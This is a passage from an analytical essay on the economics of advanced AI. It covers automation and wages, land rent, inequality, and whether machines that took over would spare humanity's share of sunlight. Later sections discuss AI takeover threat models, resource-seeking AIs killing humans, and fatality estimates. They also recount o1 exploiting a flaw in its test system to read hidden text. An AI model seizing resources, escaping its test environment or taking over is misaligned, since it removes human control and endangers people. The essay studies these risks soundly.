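Whether Imas or Trammell is right depends partly on σ, the elasticity of substitution between automated goods and human services. Suppose automated goods become 100 times cheaper relative to those services. People then buy 100^σ times as many automated goods relative to human services, at a hundredth of the relative price, so their relative spending changes by a factor of

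100^σ / 100 = 100^(σ − 1).

The last column of this table assumes that people start by spending half their money on each.

| Elasticity (σ) | Relative quantity of automated goods | Relative spending on automated goods | New share spent on human services |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 times as much | falls tenfold | 91% |
| 1 | 100 times as much | unchanged | 50% |
| 1.5 | 1,000 times as much | rises tenfold | 9% |
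| 2 | 10,000 times as much | rises a hundredfold | 1% |

The same fall in price can therefore make human services almost all of consumer spending or almost none of it. An elasticity of 0.5 might describe people who already have plenty of machine-made goods and want a human teacher for their children, while 2 might describe people who are happy with a machine teacher once it is cheap enough.

This calculation leaves out the effects that Imas and Trammell emphasise most. Let m be the factor by which getting richer shifts spending towards human services, and n the factor by which new inventions shift it back towards automated goods. As a rough approximation, relative spending on automated goods then changes by

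100^(σ − 1) × n / m.

With σ at 0.5, m at 2 and no new products, spending on automated goods falls twentyfold. New products would have to raise it more than twentyfold to make up for that fall. With σ at 1.5 and no new products, human services would gain only if m were above 10. Imas expects m to be large, and Trammell expects n to keep growing as long as machines keep inventing.

Imas told Patel that economists lack data on how demand responds to price, and called for a "Manhattan Project for data". He would ask people how much they would pay for a service if machines did everything, and how much if a human did one particular part. Researchers could repeat the question as the machines improved, and could check the answers by offering real choices, such as a free ride with or without a human driver. If most people still chose the human after years of using good machines, that would support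 Imas, while a preference that faded over those years would support Trammell.

Some people also expect tastes to change, with patients coming to see an AI therapist as the better product. Imas suggested to Patel that evolution could work against this, because people who prefer human company are more likely to find partners and have children. Patel replied that this depends on how people reproduce in the future. Human evolution also takes many generations, and a fast-growing economy could be transformed within one.

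Surveys could help to estimate σ and m, but not n, since nobody can say what they would pay for a product that doesn't exist yet. Records of past spending might help with n if researchers dated the arrival of each new product and traced how much human labour went into making it, including its suppliers' labour. Trammell takes Hubmer's results as a sign that new products have on average used less labour than the ones they replaced. If that has been true for a long time and in many countries, a large n is more likely.

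All these measurements concern human buyers. As Patel pointed out, machines that trade with one another have no reason to hire a human barista. If humans accounted for only 1 per cent of all spending and spent nine-tenths of that on one another's services, those services would make up only 0.9 per cent of the economy, even though people strongly preferred them.

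## Could humans afford to live in an economy run by machines?

People need an income to buy machine-made goods, however cheap those goods become, and most people today earn theirs by working. The usual argument that they could still earn an income this way alongside far more capable machines relies on comparative advantage, a principle the economist David Ricardo published in 1817. It holds that two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything.

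Suppose a machine can write 100 reports or cook 100 meals in an hour, while a human can write 1 report or cook 10 meals. In the time it takes to cook a meal, the machine could write a whole report, but the human could write only a tenth of one. If a meal trades for half a report, the human can cook for an hour and buy 5 reports with her 10 meals, instead of writing 1 herself. The machine gets 10 meals for 5 reports, whereas cooking them itself would mean writing 10 fewer reports. Both gain, even though the machine cooks 10 times as fast as the human and writes 100 times as fast.

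The same figures limit what the human can earn. A machine could cook in six minutes the 10 meals that take her an hour, so nobody would pay more for an hour of her time than for six minutes of a machine's. If machine time costs $100 an hour, she can earn up to $10 an hour. If it falls to $1, she can earn at most 10 cents. She could still buy as much machine cooking as before, because its price has fallen by the same proportion as her wage. But her wage would buy much less of anything that machines can't make cheaply, such as the land under her house. Comparative advantage guarantees that both sides can gain from trade at some wage, but not that the worker can live on that wage.

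### When the rent exceeds the wage

A worker might earn 10 a year and pay 4 of it to rent the plot of land she needs to live on. If new machines could earn 15 a year on the same plot, their owners would bid the rent up to 15, which is more than her whole wage. She would lose the plot even though her work was worth as much as before and employers still gained by hiring her. Even if the machines made her more productive and her wage rose to 14, she couldn't pay the rent.

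People who own land fare differently:

| Plots owned | Income at a rent of 4 | Left after housing | Income at a rent of 15 | Left after housing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 6 | 10 | 5 too little |
| One, to live on | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Two, one of them let | 14 | 14 | 25 | 25 |

If a landowner with two plots rented one to the worker before the machines arrived, the two people had an average income of 12. After the machines arrive, the worker has nowhere to live, even though the pair's average income has risen to 17.5.

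Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who has long warned about superintelligence, makes this objection in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, from MIRI (formerly the Singularity Institute). He points out that comparative advantage didn't save horses from the glue factory once cars arrived, because a horse's work can be worth less than its hay. It also didn't make European settlers trade peacefully with Native Americans and leave them their land, which could be worth more to the settlers than its inhabitants' labour. Textbook examples leave out this problem by assuming that both parties will go on existing and working.

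The horses are a good comparison only for people who have nothing but their labour to sell. People with property could also earn rent from it, whereas the horses owned no land to rent to farmers with tractors. Native Americans occupied the land and lost it anyway, which raises the separate question of whether anyone would respect human ownership. Even if everyone did, people without property could still earn too little to live on.

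### Wages tied to the price of computing

Economists have a better reply than comparative advantage alone. Even a superintelligence has opportunity costs, since it can't use the same computer for two jobs at once, so it might gain by leaving some work to humans. Benzell and Fradkin's *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?* discusses this possibility, along with a paper by the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo that works out what it would mean for wages.

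Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, assumes that machines can do any kind of work given enough computing power, or "compute", and that the supply of compute keeps growing. In the simplest case, where growth requires every kind of work, total output eventually becomes

Y = A × (Q + H),

where Q is the amount of compute, H is the amount it would take to replace all human workers, and A is what one unit of compute produces. A worker whose job would take h units of compute earns A × h, because hiring her frees those units for other uses. This is the rule from the cooking example, with compute in place of six minutes of machine time.

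If A is 1 and H is 100, growth in compute has these effects:

| Compute | Output | Total wages | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| 900 | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| 99,900 | 100,000 | 100 | 0.1% |

Wages stay where they are while the economy grows, and almost all income goes to the owners of compute. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second, and that the economy's compute could eventually reach 10^54. At the higher figure, eight billion brains perform about 10^28, so labour's share of income would be about one part in 10^26.

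Not every job would go to machines. Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy, which an economy needs to keep growing, from supplementary work, such as hospitality and live performance, which growth does not depend on. Machines would eventually take on all the bottleneck work, but much of the supplementary work might not be important enough to automate, a point Fortune (2026) emphasised. Many people could therefore keep familiar jobs, but their pay would not rise with the economy, because employers would replace anyone who earned more than the cost of the compute needed to replace them. Restrepo assumes that enough compute can make up for the lack of a human touch. Imas would dispute this for services that people value because a human provides them.

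The most encouraging result is Restrepo's argument that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before the machines arrived. If a representative 1 per cent of them moved to a zone without AI and worked as people used to, they would produce as much as 1 per cent of workers did before. If they had been earning less than that in the machine economy, the move would raise total output. But a competitive economy already uses people where they produce most, so the move cannot raise output, and their wages must be at least as high as the old ones.

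The argument fails if production also needs land or energy, because the people in the zone would have to bid against machines for both. Restrepo acknowledges this but argues that it is not a major worry, because AI would help expand the supply of both. Even if it did not, he argues, total income from labour, land and other scarce inputs would still rise, and people own those inputs just as they own their labour. But some people own far more of those inputs than others. In the rent example, the worker without land can no longer afford a home, even though wages and rents together rise a great deal.

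In *Discussion*, a commentary on Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) consider the benefit to workers "much less assured" than he does. Materials such as rare earth minerals might still limit growth. Wages have also tended to fall when machines took over the most expert parts of a job. And if the owners of AI gained overwhelming political power, workers might not receive what their work was worth. They add that machines can often do a job long before they are cheap enough to be used for it. For tasks that need computer vision, they cite an estimate that employing people will make sense for decades, even if automation costs halve every year. This is a good reason to expect a slow transition from today's economy, but a weaker one after a Singularity, when machines might cut costs much faster. A delay also does not change where wages end up.

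The transition could be hard even if total wages eventually rose. Restrepo finds that wages change gradually if a shortage of compute limits the pace of automation, because firms automate each task only when they can spare the compute. If compute is plentiful and the pace depends on new software, some workers will earn very high wages while theirs is the only skill that machines lack, then take a sudden pay cut when machines acquire it.

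Restrepo makes a strong case that human labour would not become worthless, since people could still earn a wage for work that saves scarce compute. But he measures that wage in output, while people must also pay for land and energy.

### A Malthusian race

In a 2017 paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz asked what would happen if machines acquired resources for themselves instead of only working for human owners. In this scenario, humans and machines both need resources to survive and multiply. Machines keep getting better at producing goods and cheaper to build, while a human needs about as much food and space as ever. Korinek and Stiglitz expect humans to lose this competition for resources in the long run unless someone intervenes.

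They don't expect the losses to be obvious at first. Early on, machines mostly need things that few people care about, such as silicon, and humanity as a whole gains a great deal by trading with them, although some workers lose. Later, the machines become so numerous that they compete for land and energy, pushing prices beyond what ordinary people can pay. The human population might then shrink without anyone starving, because people who couldn't afford enough space and education for their children would have fewer of them. Similar competition could develop between humans if the richest used technology to make themselves far more intelligent than everyone else.

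Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, turned this into a model in which humans and machines depend on the same fixed factor, such as land. A simple numerical version shows how it works. Suppose land receives half of all income, a human does 1 unit of work and a machine does a units, and each of them needs 1 unit of output a year to keep going. With N humans and M machines, output is

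Y = 10 × √(N + aM),

where the 10 reflects the fixed amount of land. Without machines, the land supports 100 humans, who produce 100 units between them.

If a machine does 1.5 times as much work as a human, the first one raises output by only about 0.75 units, because it shares the land with everyone else, but it uses up 1 unit. Machines therefore leave less for humans, and with 20 of them the land supports only about 89 humans. If a machine does 6 times as much work as a human, the first one adds about 3 units and still uses up only 1. Humans can live on the surplus if they receive it.

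Korinek's general condition for machines to increase the number of humans that the land can support is

(1 − α) × A_m / s_m > A_h / s_h.

A_m and A_h are the productivity of a machine and a human, s_m and s_h are their subsistence costs, and α is land's share of income. In the example, α is one half and the subsistence costs are equal, so a machine has to be more than twice as productive as a human.

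Meeting this condition makes it possible for more humans to live, but ownership of the land decides whether they do. When a machine does 6 times as much work as a human, the two populations settle at these levels:

| Share of the land that humans own | Humans | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| All | 180 | 120 |
| Half | 129 | 331 |
| A tenth | 31 | 541 |
| None | 0 | 600 |

Even in the first row, a human earns only about 0.17 by working and receives the other 0.83 as rent. In the last row, a human could earn only about 0.08, less than a tenth of what she needs. Yet the economy in that row produces more than the economy in any other row, and machines buy everything it makes. Korinek concludes that an economy does not need humans to provide demand.

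He finds that if machines keep improving, human wages and the human population fall towards zero unless one of three conditions holds. The first is that machines have no property rights, so humans keep all the income beyond what the machines need to run. The second is that machines have no use for any of the land, energy or other fixed resources that go into human consumption. The third is that human labour remains essential for something machines need. The last two seem unlikely to hold for long after a Singularity, because almost everything people consume takes energy, which machines also need, and a superintelligence would have a strong incentive to find substitutes for human labour.

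The first condition is stricter than the example requires, because humans would gain from further progress if they owned half the land and could never lose it. With machines 20 times as productive as humans, that half would support about 390 people. The danger is that the human share might shrink. Using a later version of the model, *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (Korinek, 2018) lists several ways this could happen. Machines might save more patiently than humans, earn more from each resource, or take resources by trickery or force.

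The model also assumes that both populations grow until everyone is at subsistence, which humans in rich countries have not done for a long time. If the 100 humans owned all the land and didn't increase in number, and machines were 6 times as productive as humans, each human would have about 1.67 units instead of 1. The assumption of fixed land fits the late period better than the early one. Today, only about 5 per cent of the world's income comes from natural resources outside cities. In the early period, most people's incomes would therefore depend more on who owned the machines than on who owned the land.

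### Who would own the machines?

If humans owned all the machines, they could be very rich without earning wages. The economist Bryan Caplan made this point on Econlib in a debate with Hanson about emulated brains. He expected humans in Hanson's scenario to become "fabulously wealthy people of leisure", and asked whether anyone should feel sorry for the majority shareholders of General Motors because they don't assemble cars themselves. This is a good answer to the worry that humans would lose their dignity or influence if they stopped working, but it doesn't apply to people who own no shares.

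In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) examine how unequal such an economy might be. The economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to rise over the generations because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because capital had diminishing returns and wages rose as the rich accumulated more of it. This has kept capital's share of income in rich countries between roughly 20 and 40 per cent. Once machines can also supply the labour, that share can approach 100 per cent.

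Income would then be at least as unequal as the ownership of capital. Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everybody has the same and close to 1 if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel give these figures:

| What the figure describes | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| Income in the United States, before redistribution | 0.42 |
| Income in South Africa in 2014, the highest on record for any country | 0.63 |
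| Wealth in the United States | 0.75 |
| Ownership of public company shares in the United States | well over 0.9 |
| Income after full automation, if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return | perhaps 0.95 |

The last figure is higher than today's figure for wealth because some kinds of wealth would gain far more than others. About half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is in property, mostly their own homes. Company shares would gain much more than a cheap house in Kansas City, which contributes nothing to making robots, but 42 per cent of Americans own no shares. Inequality could then rise further, because the rich tend to save more, as in Trammell's comparison of thrifty and extravagant owners, and can invest in private companies that are closed to small savers.

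The gap between countries might widen too. Poor countries have been catching up by importing equipment that makes their workers more productive. If equipment no longer needs workers, investors would have little reason to put it where workers are plentiful, and each country's income would depend mostly on the capital it started with.

The main economic criticism is that capital does not replace labour easily enough for inequality to spiral in this way. *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, a reply to the essay, points out that most estimates put the elasticity of substitution between them well below 1, which is too low. Trammell and Patel accept those estimates for the past. Like Nordhaus's tests, the estimates are weak evidence about machines that could do most jobs. The criticism would be much stronger if people kept spending a large share of their money on human services, as Imas expects. Stratechery's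 *AI and the Human Condition*, another response, suggests that making content has a large potential upside, but its author admits that this may be wishful thinking.

In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz complains that people who make economic arguments about AI often leave their key assumptions unstated, and that some of these assumptions are false. Trammell and Patel rely on the large assumption that human owners will keep their property however powerful the machines become. If that is wrong, how shares are distributed among humans may hardly matter.

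Even if Trammell and Patel are right about inequality, it would not necessarily make anyone poor. A Gini coefficient measures inequality, while the rent example depends on how much the poorest can pay. Trammell and Patel also note that wages might be very high in a fully automated economy. Suppose average income were 1,000 times the subsistence cost and the poorer half of the population received only 0.2 per cent of all income. People in that half would still have 4 times the subsistence cost on average, enough to live on. But if machines then bid up land and energy until the subsistence cost rose fivefold, the same income would no longer be enough.

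### What people would need to own or receive

Korinek and Stiglitz propose reserving some land and other scarce resources for humans, who would not be allowed to sell them to machines. Such a "reservation" would protect people from rising prices, as owning a plot does in the rent example. Without the ban on sales, machines might offer a high price for land because they could earn more from it, and humans might be too impatient to refuse. A family that sold its plot and spent the money would be in the same position as the worker without land, and so would its descendants.

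Energy needs a slightly different rule because people use it up. A household with a single large stock of fuel would eventually run out, so Korinek and Stiglitz suggest permanent rights to a certain amount of energy each year. Any fixed reserve would also have to allow for population growth.

People could instead receive money, as long as the payments kept up with prices. When the rent rises from 4 to 15, the worker needs an extra 11 a year to live as well as before. If the rent later rises to 30, she needs an extra 26 instead of 11, and a fixed payment of 11 would leave her unable to pay even the rent. Korinek and Stiglitz therefore suggest regularly adjusting the payments to the prices of land and energy. Adjusting them to average prices might not be enough, because cheaper machine-made goods could pull the average down while rents rose.

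They see such payments as a form of insurance. People who didn't yet know whether they would own the machines or compete with them for work would have agreed that the winners should compensate the losers. The risk is no longer remote, so workers can't buy that insurance cheaply today, and governments would have to provide it through taxes and transfers.

A tax on land and other fixed resources is an attractive way to pay for it, because the tax doesn't reduce their supply. Trammell and Patel object that it couldn't contain inequality, since it could raise at most the 5 per cent or so of income that now goes to natural resources. They are right about inequality, but the objection is much weaker for subsistence. If the economy grew a thousandfold and natural resources still received 5 per cent of income, that share would be 50 times today's total world output. A small part of it could keep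 everyone comfortable as long as land and energy stayed cheap. If machines later bid up those prices, the tax would raise more when people needed larger payments.

To limit inequality itself, Trammell and Patel recommend a steeply progressive tax on capital, with especially high rates on large inheritances. They admit that the tax would slow growth, because growth in an automated economy depends on saving. It would also be hard to enforce in only one country. Suppose an investor has equal capital in two countries, and when one raises its tax, she puts all her new investment in the other. At a return of 5 per cent a year, it would take around a decade for her to have twice as much capital in the lower-tax country as in the other, but at 100 per cent it would take no more than a year. Robot factories could also move to places without workers, including the open sea and space, so the tax would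 need worldwide cooperation.

They also consider limits on how much people may spend. A minimum would stop the thriftiest owners' wealth from outgrowing everyone else's. A maximum would stop poorer owners from using up the assets that they and their descendants depend on, which is also the purpose of Korinek and Stiglitz's restriction on selling land. Both the maximum and the land restriction would limit what owners can do with their property, because a family that lost it might never be able to earn it back in an economy where work pays little.

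Restrepo suggests paying a universal income out of the gains, or treating compute as a public resource and sharing its returns. With public ownership, people's share of the returns would grow with the machine economy, while their wages would not. Korinek proposes steering technology in directions that are better for humans. This might help during the transition, but Trammell and Patel think that trying to keep human labour essential forever is hopeless, because the reward for replacing it would keep growing.

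Each of these proposals would have to give every person a secure claim on enough land, energy and machine-made goods to live on, whatever her work was worth. A better test of this than average wealth is whether the person who owns the least could still afford to live at the prices machines could pay. In the rent example, the two people's average income rose by nearly half even though one of them lost her home.

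## Would powerful machines leave humans a small share of the resources?

Rights to land, energy or income protect people only while somebody enforces them. Suppose machines held all the power, so nobody could enforce these rights, and humans could offer nothing that machines couldn't make more cheaply themselves. The hopeful argument is that humans would still be safe because they need so little. The Sun gives off about two billion times as much light as Earth receives, so a superintelligence could take nearly all of it and leave Earth as it is.

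### What would Earth's sunlight cost?

If R is Earth's radius and d its distance from the Sun, Earth blocks a disc of area πR², while sunlight at that distance spreads over a sphere of area 4πd². Earth therefore catches

πR² / 4πd² = (R/2d)² ≈ 4.5×10^-10

of the Sun's output. Machines that surrounded the Sun with a swarm of collectors would lose that fraction by letting Earth's light through.

The gap would have to follow Earth, which is awkward because collectors closer to the Sun orbit faster and keep passing in front of the planet. Each one would have to turn edge-on at the right moment. A simpler rule would keep a whole ring open all year, as wide as Earth and as long as its orbit. The ring has an area of 2πd × 2R, so it would cost

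4πdR / 4πd² = R/d ≈ 4.3×10^-5.

That is about 94,000 times (4d/R) as much as the moving gap, because the ring has the area of that many Earth-sized discs and Earth fills only one at a time.

Yudkowsky compares the cost of the moving gap with a gift from Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, whose fortune he puts at $170 billion. The same conversion works for other amounts of energy:

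| What the machines leave | Share of the Sun's output | Same share of $170 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Enough to run eight billion human bodies, at 100 watts each | 2×10^-15 | 0.04 cents |
| Humanity's present energy use | 5×10^-14 | 1 cent |
| All the sunlight that reaches Earth | 4.5×10^-10 | $77 |
| A ring that stays open all year | 4.3×10^-5 | $7 million |

The last two rows treat the Sun as a point, but it is half a degree wide in Earth's sky. A permanent ring at Mercury's distance would therefore have to let through about 0.7 per cent of the Sun's light for the whole disc to be visible from Earth. Collectors beyond Earth's orbit could catch most of the light that got through but missed Earth.

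One reader of Yudkowsky's essay pointed out another problem. The swarm would eventually turn the light it caught into waste heat, so a swarm inside Earth's orbit would send Earth about as much energy in infrared as the Sun sends now. If the swarm also left a gap for sunlight to reach Earth, the planet would warm by around 50 °C even without feedbacks, unless the machines directed their heat elsewhere or put an infrared shield in front of it. Without the gap, Earth might stay warm, but it would be dark and its plants would die.

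An agent that has some reason to spare Earth would still give up little by doing so, even if the loss were 0.7 per cent.

### Why would a machine pay even that?

Yudkowsky replies that even a small loss is a reason not to share. Arnault could give a stranger $77 without noticing, but he doesn't, because the gift would serve no purpose of his. Similarly, a hole in the swarm that let sunlight reach Earth would leave a machine with slightly less energy for its goals. The machine would have a reason to leave the hole open only if it valued something on Earth.

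He adds that the hopeful argument barely depends on the size of the solar system. A machine that cared about humans could keep everyone's body running with a tiny part of the sunlight that falls on Earth, and having more energy to spare wouldn't give a machine a motive to share if it didn't care.

Some readers thought the billionaire was a poor example. One estimated that Arnault had given about $100 million to charity, enough for 1.3 million gifts of $77. Another noted that giving everyone on Earth $77 would cost more than he has, whereas the machines would need to spare only one Earth. Yudkowsky answers that someone who handed out $77 at random would run out of money long before reaching any particular person.

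The example does show that wealth alone doesn't make a gift to a given stranger likely. But people on Earth would have built the machines, so the machines might have some attitude towards Earth that they wouldn't have towards a random recipient.

### Do most goals make more resources useful?

An indifferent machine would take Earth's sunlight only if it had a use for it. The usual argument that it would have one is instrumental convergence, the claim that very different goals lead to some of the same intermediate aims. Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that acquiring resources is one of these aims. A machine whose goal is to prove theorems and one whose goal is to make paperclips can both do more with more energy and matter.

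Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares turned the claim into a mathematical model in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016). They divide the world into regions, and the machine is indifferent to what happens in the region where humans live. It still takes that region's resources whenever they would be more useful to it elsewhere than the resources needed to extract them. Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* makes the point informally by arguing that a machine doesn't have to choose between the Sun and Earth's living matter, because it can use both.

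The argument assumes that more energy would always be of some use to the machine. This would be true even for many goals that sound limited. A machine whose only goal was to keep one museum at 20 °C could still use more energy for spare heaters and guards, which might raise its chance of success from 99.99 to 99.999 per cent.

Such gains can become extremely small, however. Suppose a machine gets halfway to the most it could ever value with 1 per cent of the Sun's output, and each further 1 per cent halves the remaining distance. Once it had nearly all of that output, the sunlight that reaches Earth would add only about 2.5×10^-38 of the maximum, compared with 4.5×10^-10 for a machine that valued every watt equally. If nothing else mattered to them, both machines would take the sunlight, but the first would need a far weaker reason to give it up.

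Yudkowsky doubts that developers would stop at easily satisfied machines. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, he writes, the company would count it as a failure and build another. He also expects that at least one part of a complicated set of goals would always benefit from more energy. Even for a lazy machine, the easiest course might be to build an industrious one to serve it.

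He thinks training AI on hard problems also makes it persistent. His example is a 2024 security test in which OpenAI's o1 had to break into a program that had failed to start. The model found a flaw in the test system, started a new copy of the program with an instruction to reveal the hidden text, and read it.

That is good evidence of persistence at a task but weaker evidence of a drive to acquire unlimited resources, since o1 was finishing the job it had been given. By contrast, one of Yudkowsky's readers noted that HexHex, a program that learned to play the board game Hex, often takes more moves than it needs when it is sure to win, because its training rewarded winning and ignored speed. How hard a system keeps pushing after it has succeeded seems to depend on what its training rewarded.

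Some AIs may want things that take few resources to provide. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* gives the example of an AI that wants its developers to reinforce its behaviour, and recommends satisfying such preferences where possible. It warns that this would no longer be a solution once AIs were vastly more powerful than humanity.

Satiation would reliably protect Earth only if every machine were satiated, or if the satisfied machines cared enough to stop the others. If nine machines had all the energy they wanted and a tenth did not, the tenth could use whatever the others left. It would resemble the thrifty owners in Trammell's comparison, who end up with nearly all the wealth.

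### Why might Earth cost more to spare in the early period?

The sunlight calculation applies to the late period, when the swarm is complete. In the early period, the machines are still on Earth and can reach its matter and energy first. Living things contain roughly 550 billion tonnes of carbon, and burning them all would release about 2×10^22 joules. The Sun gives off that much energy in about a twenty-thousandth of a second, but it would cover humanity's present energy use for some 30 years, so a young machine economy might find it worth having.

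Soares argues that a machine could use this energy to develop faster, and so reach more galaxies before they move too far away. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied in a comment that the gain would be negligible. He thinks that to spare humans, machines would give up more by keeping Earth habitable while industry expands. By the earlier figures for waste heat, an economy that doubled every year would harm the climate within a decade. To prevent this, the machines would have to grow more slowly or move into space sooner.

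Christiano guessed that this would delay them by closer to a month than a year. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, thinks the delay would probably be under a month and very likely under a year. Both are guesses about an industry that doesn't exist, and they assume that machines can move off Earth quickly.

A month's delay would hardly matter to a patient machine with no rivals. On Ord's estimate of how fast galaxies slip away, it would put about 1.7×10^-11 of the reachable galaxies beyond the machine's range. Leaving a gap in the swarm to let sunlight reach Earth would give up far less, only about 4×10^-30 of all the starlight within reach. The loss from sparing humans would therefore come almost entirely from the delay.

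A race would change this completely. Suppose two machine economies are the same size, and one of them stops growing for a while to protect Earth. Its share of their combined output would fall from 50 per cent to these levels:

| Doubling time of both economies | After a delay of one month | After a delay of one year |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 48.6% | 33% |
| One month | 33% | 0.02% |

The loss would last as long as both economies grew at the same rate. If the larger economy could use its lead to defeat the smaller one, even 48.6 per cent might be too little. Christiano thinks that if AIs seized effectively all power, conflict between powerful AI systems would be the most likely reason for humanity to die afterwards. A few days' delay would barely reduce the machines' combined resources, but it could decide which machines got them.

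Humans could also create a rival, since, as Soares points out, people who had just built one superintelligence might build another. He thinks a machine would find it easier to take them apart than to watch them forever. Another participant in the discussion replied that several machine guards for each person would use little energy compared with what human bodies use. Ten guards per person, each running on 100 watts, would need 8 trillion watts in total, which is 40 per cent of humanity's present power use but only 2×10^-14 of the Sun's output. Soares's reason is therefore serious in the first years but very weak later, provided that humans survive those years.

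*John Clark Levin's Shortform* disputes the assumption that people would stand by while machines built over their habitat. Levin expects people to fight back, and thinks the result would probably be either relatively few deaths or extinction. If so, the early period would be even more dangerous than the energy figures suggest, because machines would have to consider resistance as well as delay.

### Could a slight concern for humans be enough?

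Because the costs are so small, a machine wouldn't have to care much. Let w be the value it places on human survival, as a fraction of the value it places on all the resources it could ever control, and let c be the fraction of those resources that sparing humans would use up. It spares them if

w > c.

Greenblatt estimates that preserving Earth would use less than a billionth of the resources within reach. Keeping people alive in a shelter while industry ruined the planet would take less, and keeping them only as uploads might take about a trillionth. If w were a ten-billionth, a machine might keep everyone as an upload and still boil the oceans.

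In his comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano estimates that a machine would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by killing humans. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and he argues that most societies would happily spend far more than that on preserving the environment or respecting gods that hardly anybody believes in. He concludes that even a very weak preference about humans, for or against, would matter more to a machine than the resources it could gain by killing them.

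Competition would not easily remove a preference for leaving humans a small share, because it would slow the machines' growth so little. If the preference reduced a machine's growth by a billionth in each round of copying, machines without it would gain only about 0.1 per cent on the others after a million rounds. In Ely and Szentes's model, by contrast, a program spread quickly because it made 1 per cent more machines in every round.

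Greenblatt lists several ways in which a machine's slight concern for humans could still fail to protect them. An impatient machine might value this month so much more than the distant future that it would not accept even a short delay. Machines in an industrial race might be unable to agree on a pause. Or a machine might never get round to something so unimportant to it, as often happens with people and organisations. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay suggested that a machine might be willing to pay a dollar for someone's survival, but that person's air, food and shelter could cost much more once industry was taking Earth apart.

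Greenblatt adds that a machine might keep humans alive because aliens it met later could reward it for doing so, or because it feared it was being tested in a simulation. Soares accepts that a machine might store people's brain states and sell them to aliens, but finds little comfort in that. These possibilities can't be dismissed, since even a very weak motive would be enough, but nobody has any evidence about what such aliens would want.

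Greenblatt thinks there is about an 85 per cent chance that AIs which took over would have at least a slight motive to keep humans alive, and about a 20 per cent chance that such a motive would not be enough. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives roughly a 70 per cent chance that the motive exists and is enough. One reader agreed with the structure of the argument but put the chance of any such motive at no more than 10 to 15 per cent, which gives at most 8 to 12 per cent with the same allowance for failure. The estimates differ because the two men disagree about how likely the motive is, and neither measured it.

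If AIs take over, Greenblatt expects about half of humanity to die and puts the chance of extinction at about 25 per cent. He counts deaths from the takeover itself and from AIs whose goals include killing people. Christiano gives roughly even odds that a takeover would kill billions.

### Would the concern be for humans as they are?

Soares disputes the argument that a machine with slight concern for humans would leave them a small share. He thinks that making a machine care even a tiny bit about humans, and keep caring as it became more capable, would be almost as hard as making it fully share human values. He also thinks a machine might care about something that merely resembles humans. It might prefer puppets it could build from humans' atoms, or an improved copy of humanity that existing humans would not accept as a continuation of themselves.

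*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, defends the bleak view. According to its online *Resources for Chapter 5*, the book responds to the suggestion that AI would leave humans alone because the universe is big. Another online page, *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, treats survival as a niche possibility and says the most likely result is that AI uses up Earth while pursuing some other goal. It adds that the book's title does not express complete certainty.

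Christiano returned to the question of motive in the comments on another of Soares's essays, *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*. He argued that humans, the only highly intelligent species anyone has observed, care a little about what weaker creatures want, even creatures with no power over them. He thinks humans would spend well over a millionth of their resources on satisfying those wants. AIs also learn from human writing, and their developers reward them for treating people well. Given all this, he sees no good reason to be confident that AIs would have less than a trillionth of the same concern.

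Soares doubts that humans care in quite this way. He wrote that he might spend $5 to give all the world's fish what they want, but not if the same $5 could help them grow into creatures that understood friendship, a change the fish might not welcome. Christiano replied that ordinary people who try to help someone notice when the person hates the help and try something else. He argued that avoiding an outcome the other side considers as bad as murder doesn't require a perfect understanding of its values.

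Another participant thought that concern for whoever happens to exist might not survive long reflection. A machine that thought carefully about kindness might prefer creating better beings to looking after existing ones. Someone else wrote that he wished chickens well and hated factory farming, but wouldn't mind a future without chickens. Christiano answered that this was a prediction about what humans would value after long reflection, and that he didn't expect them to give up 99 per cent of their kindness to existing creatures.

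A machine's slight concern for humans could also harm them. One participant asked why a machine that picked up a trillionth of human kindness wouldn't also pick up a trillionth of the human enjoyment of power or of an enemy's suffering. Christiano agreed that a machine might care about humans in ways that conflict with what humans want. He was objecting to the claim that it wouldn't care about humans at all and would kill them merely for their atoms.

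Both sides accept that sparing humans would take very little of a machine's resources in the long run, and that a completely indifferent machine with all the power would probably destroy them anyway. They disagree about whether a machine whose makers had failed to give it human values would still give some weight to what existing humans want, and whether it would keep doing so as it became more intelligent.

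How humans treat animals is thin evidence on this point, because it comes from one species, which sets up nature reserves and also keeps billions of animals in factory farms. It does show that a mind can care slightly about creatures it doesn't need, so it seems unjustified to be nearly certain that machines would have no such concern. But factory farming also shows that people often set aside slight concern for a modest gain. Humans would have to hope that machines had far less to gain from taking their land and sunlight than people gain from factory farms. That is likely once machines have spread through space, but much less likely in the first few years.

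## Does a larger total make peace more attractive than conflict?

Humans with no power would depend on the machines' goodwill. If humans could still resist, or could make something the machines wanted, the machines would have to compare what they might win by fighting with what they could get by agreement. Eric Drexler argued in a 2018 conference talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, that abundance would favour agreement.

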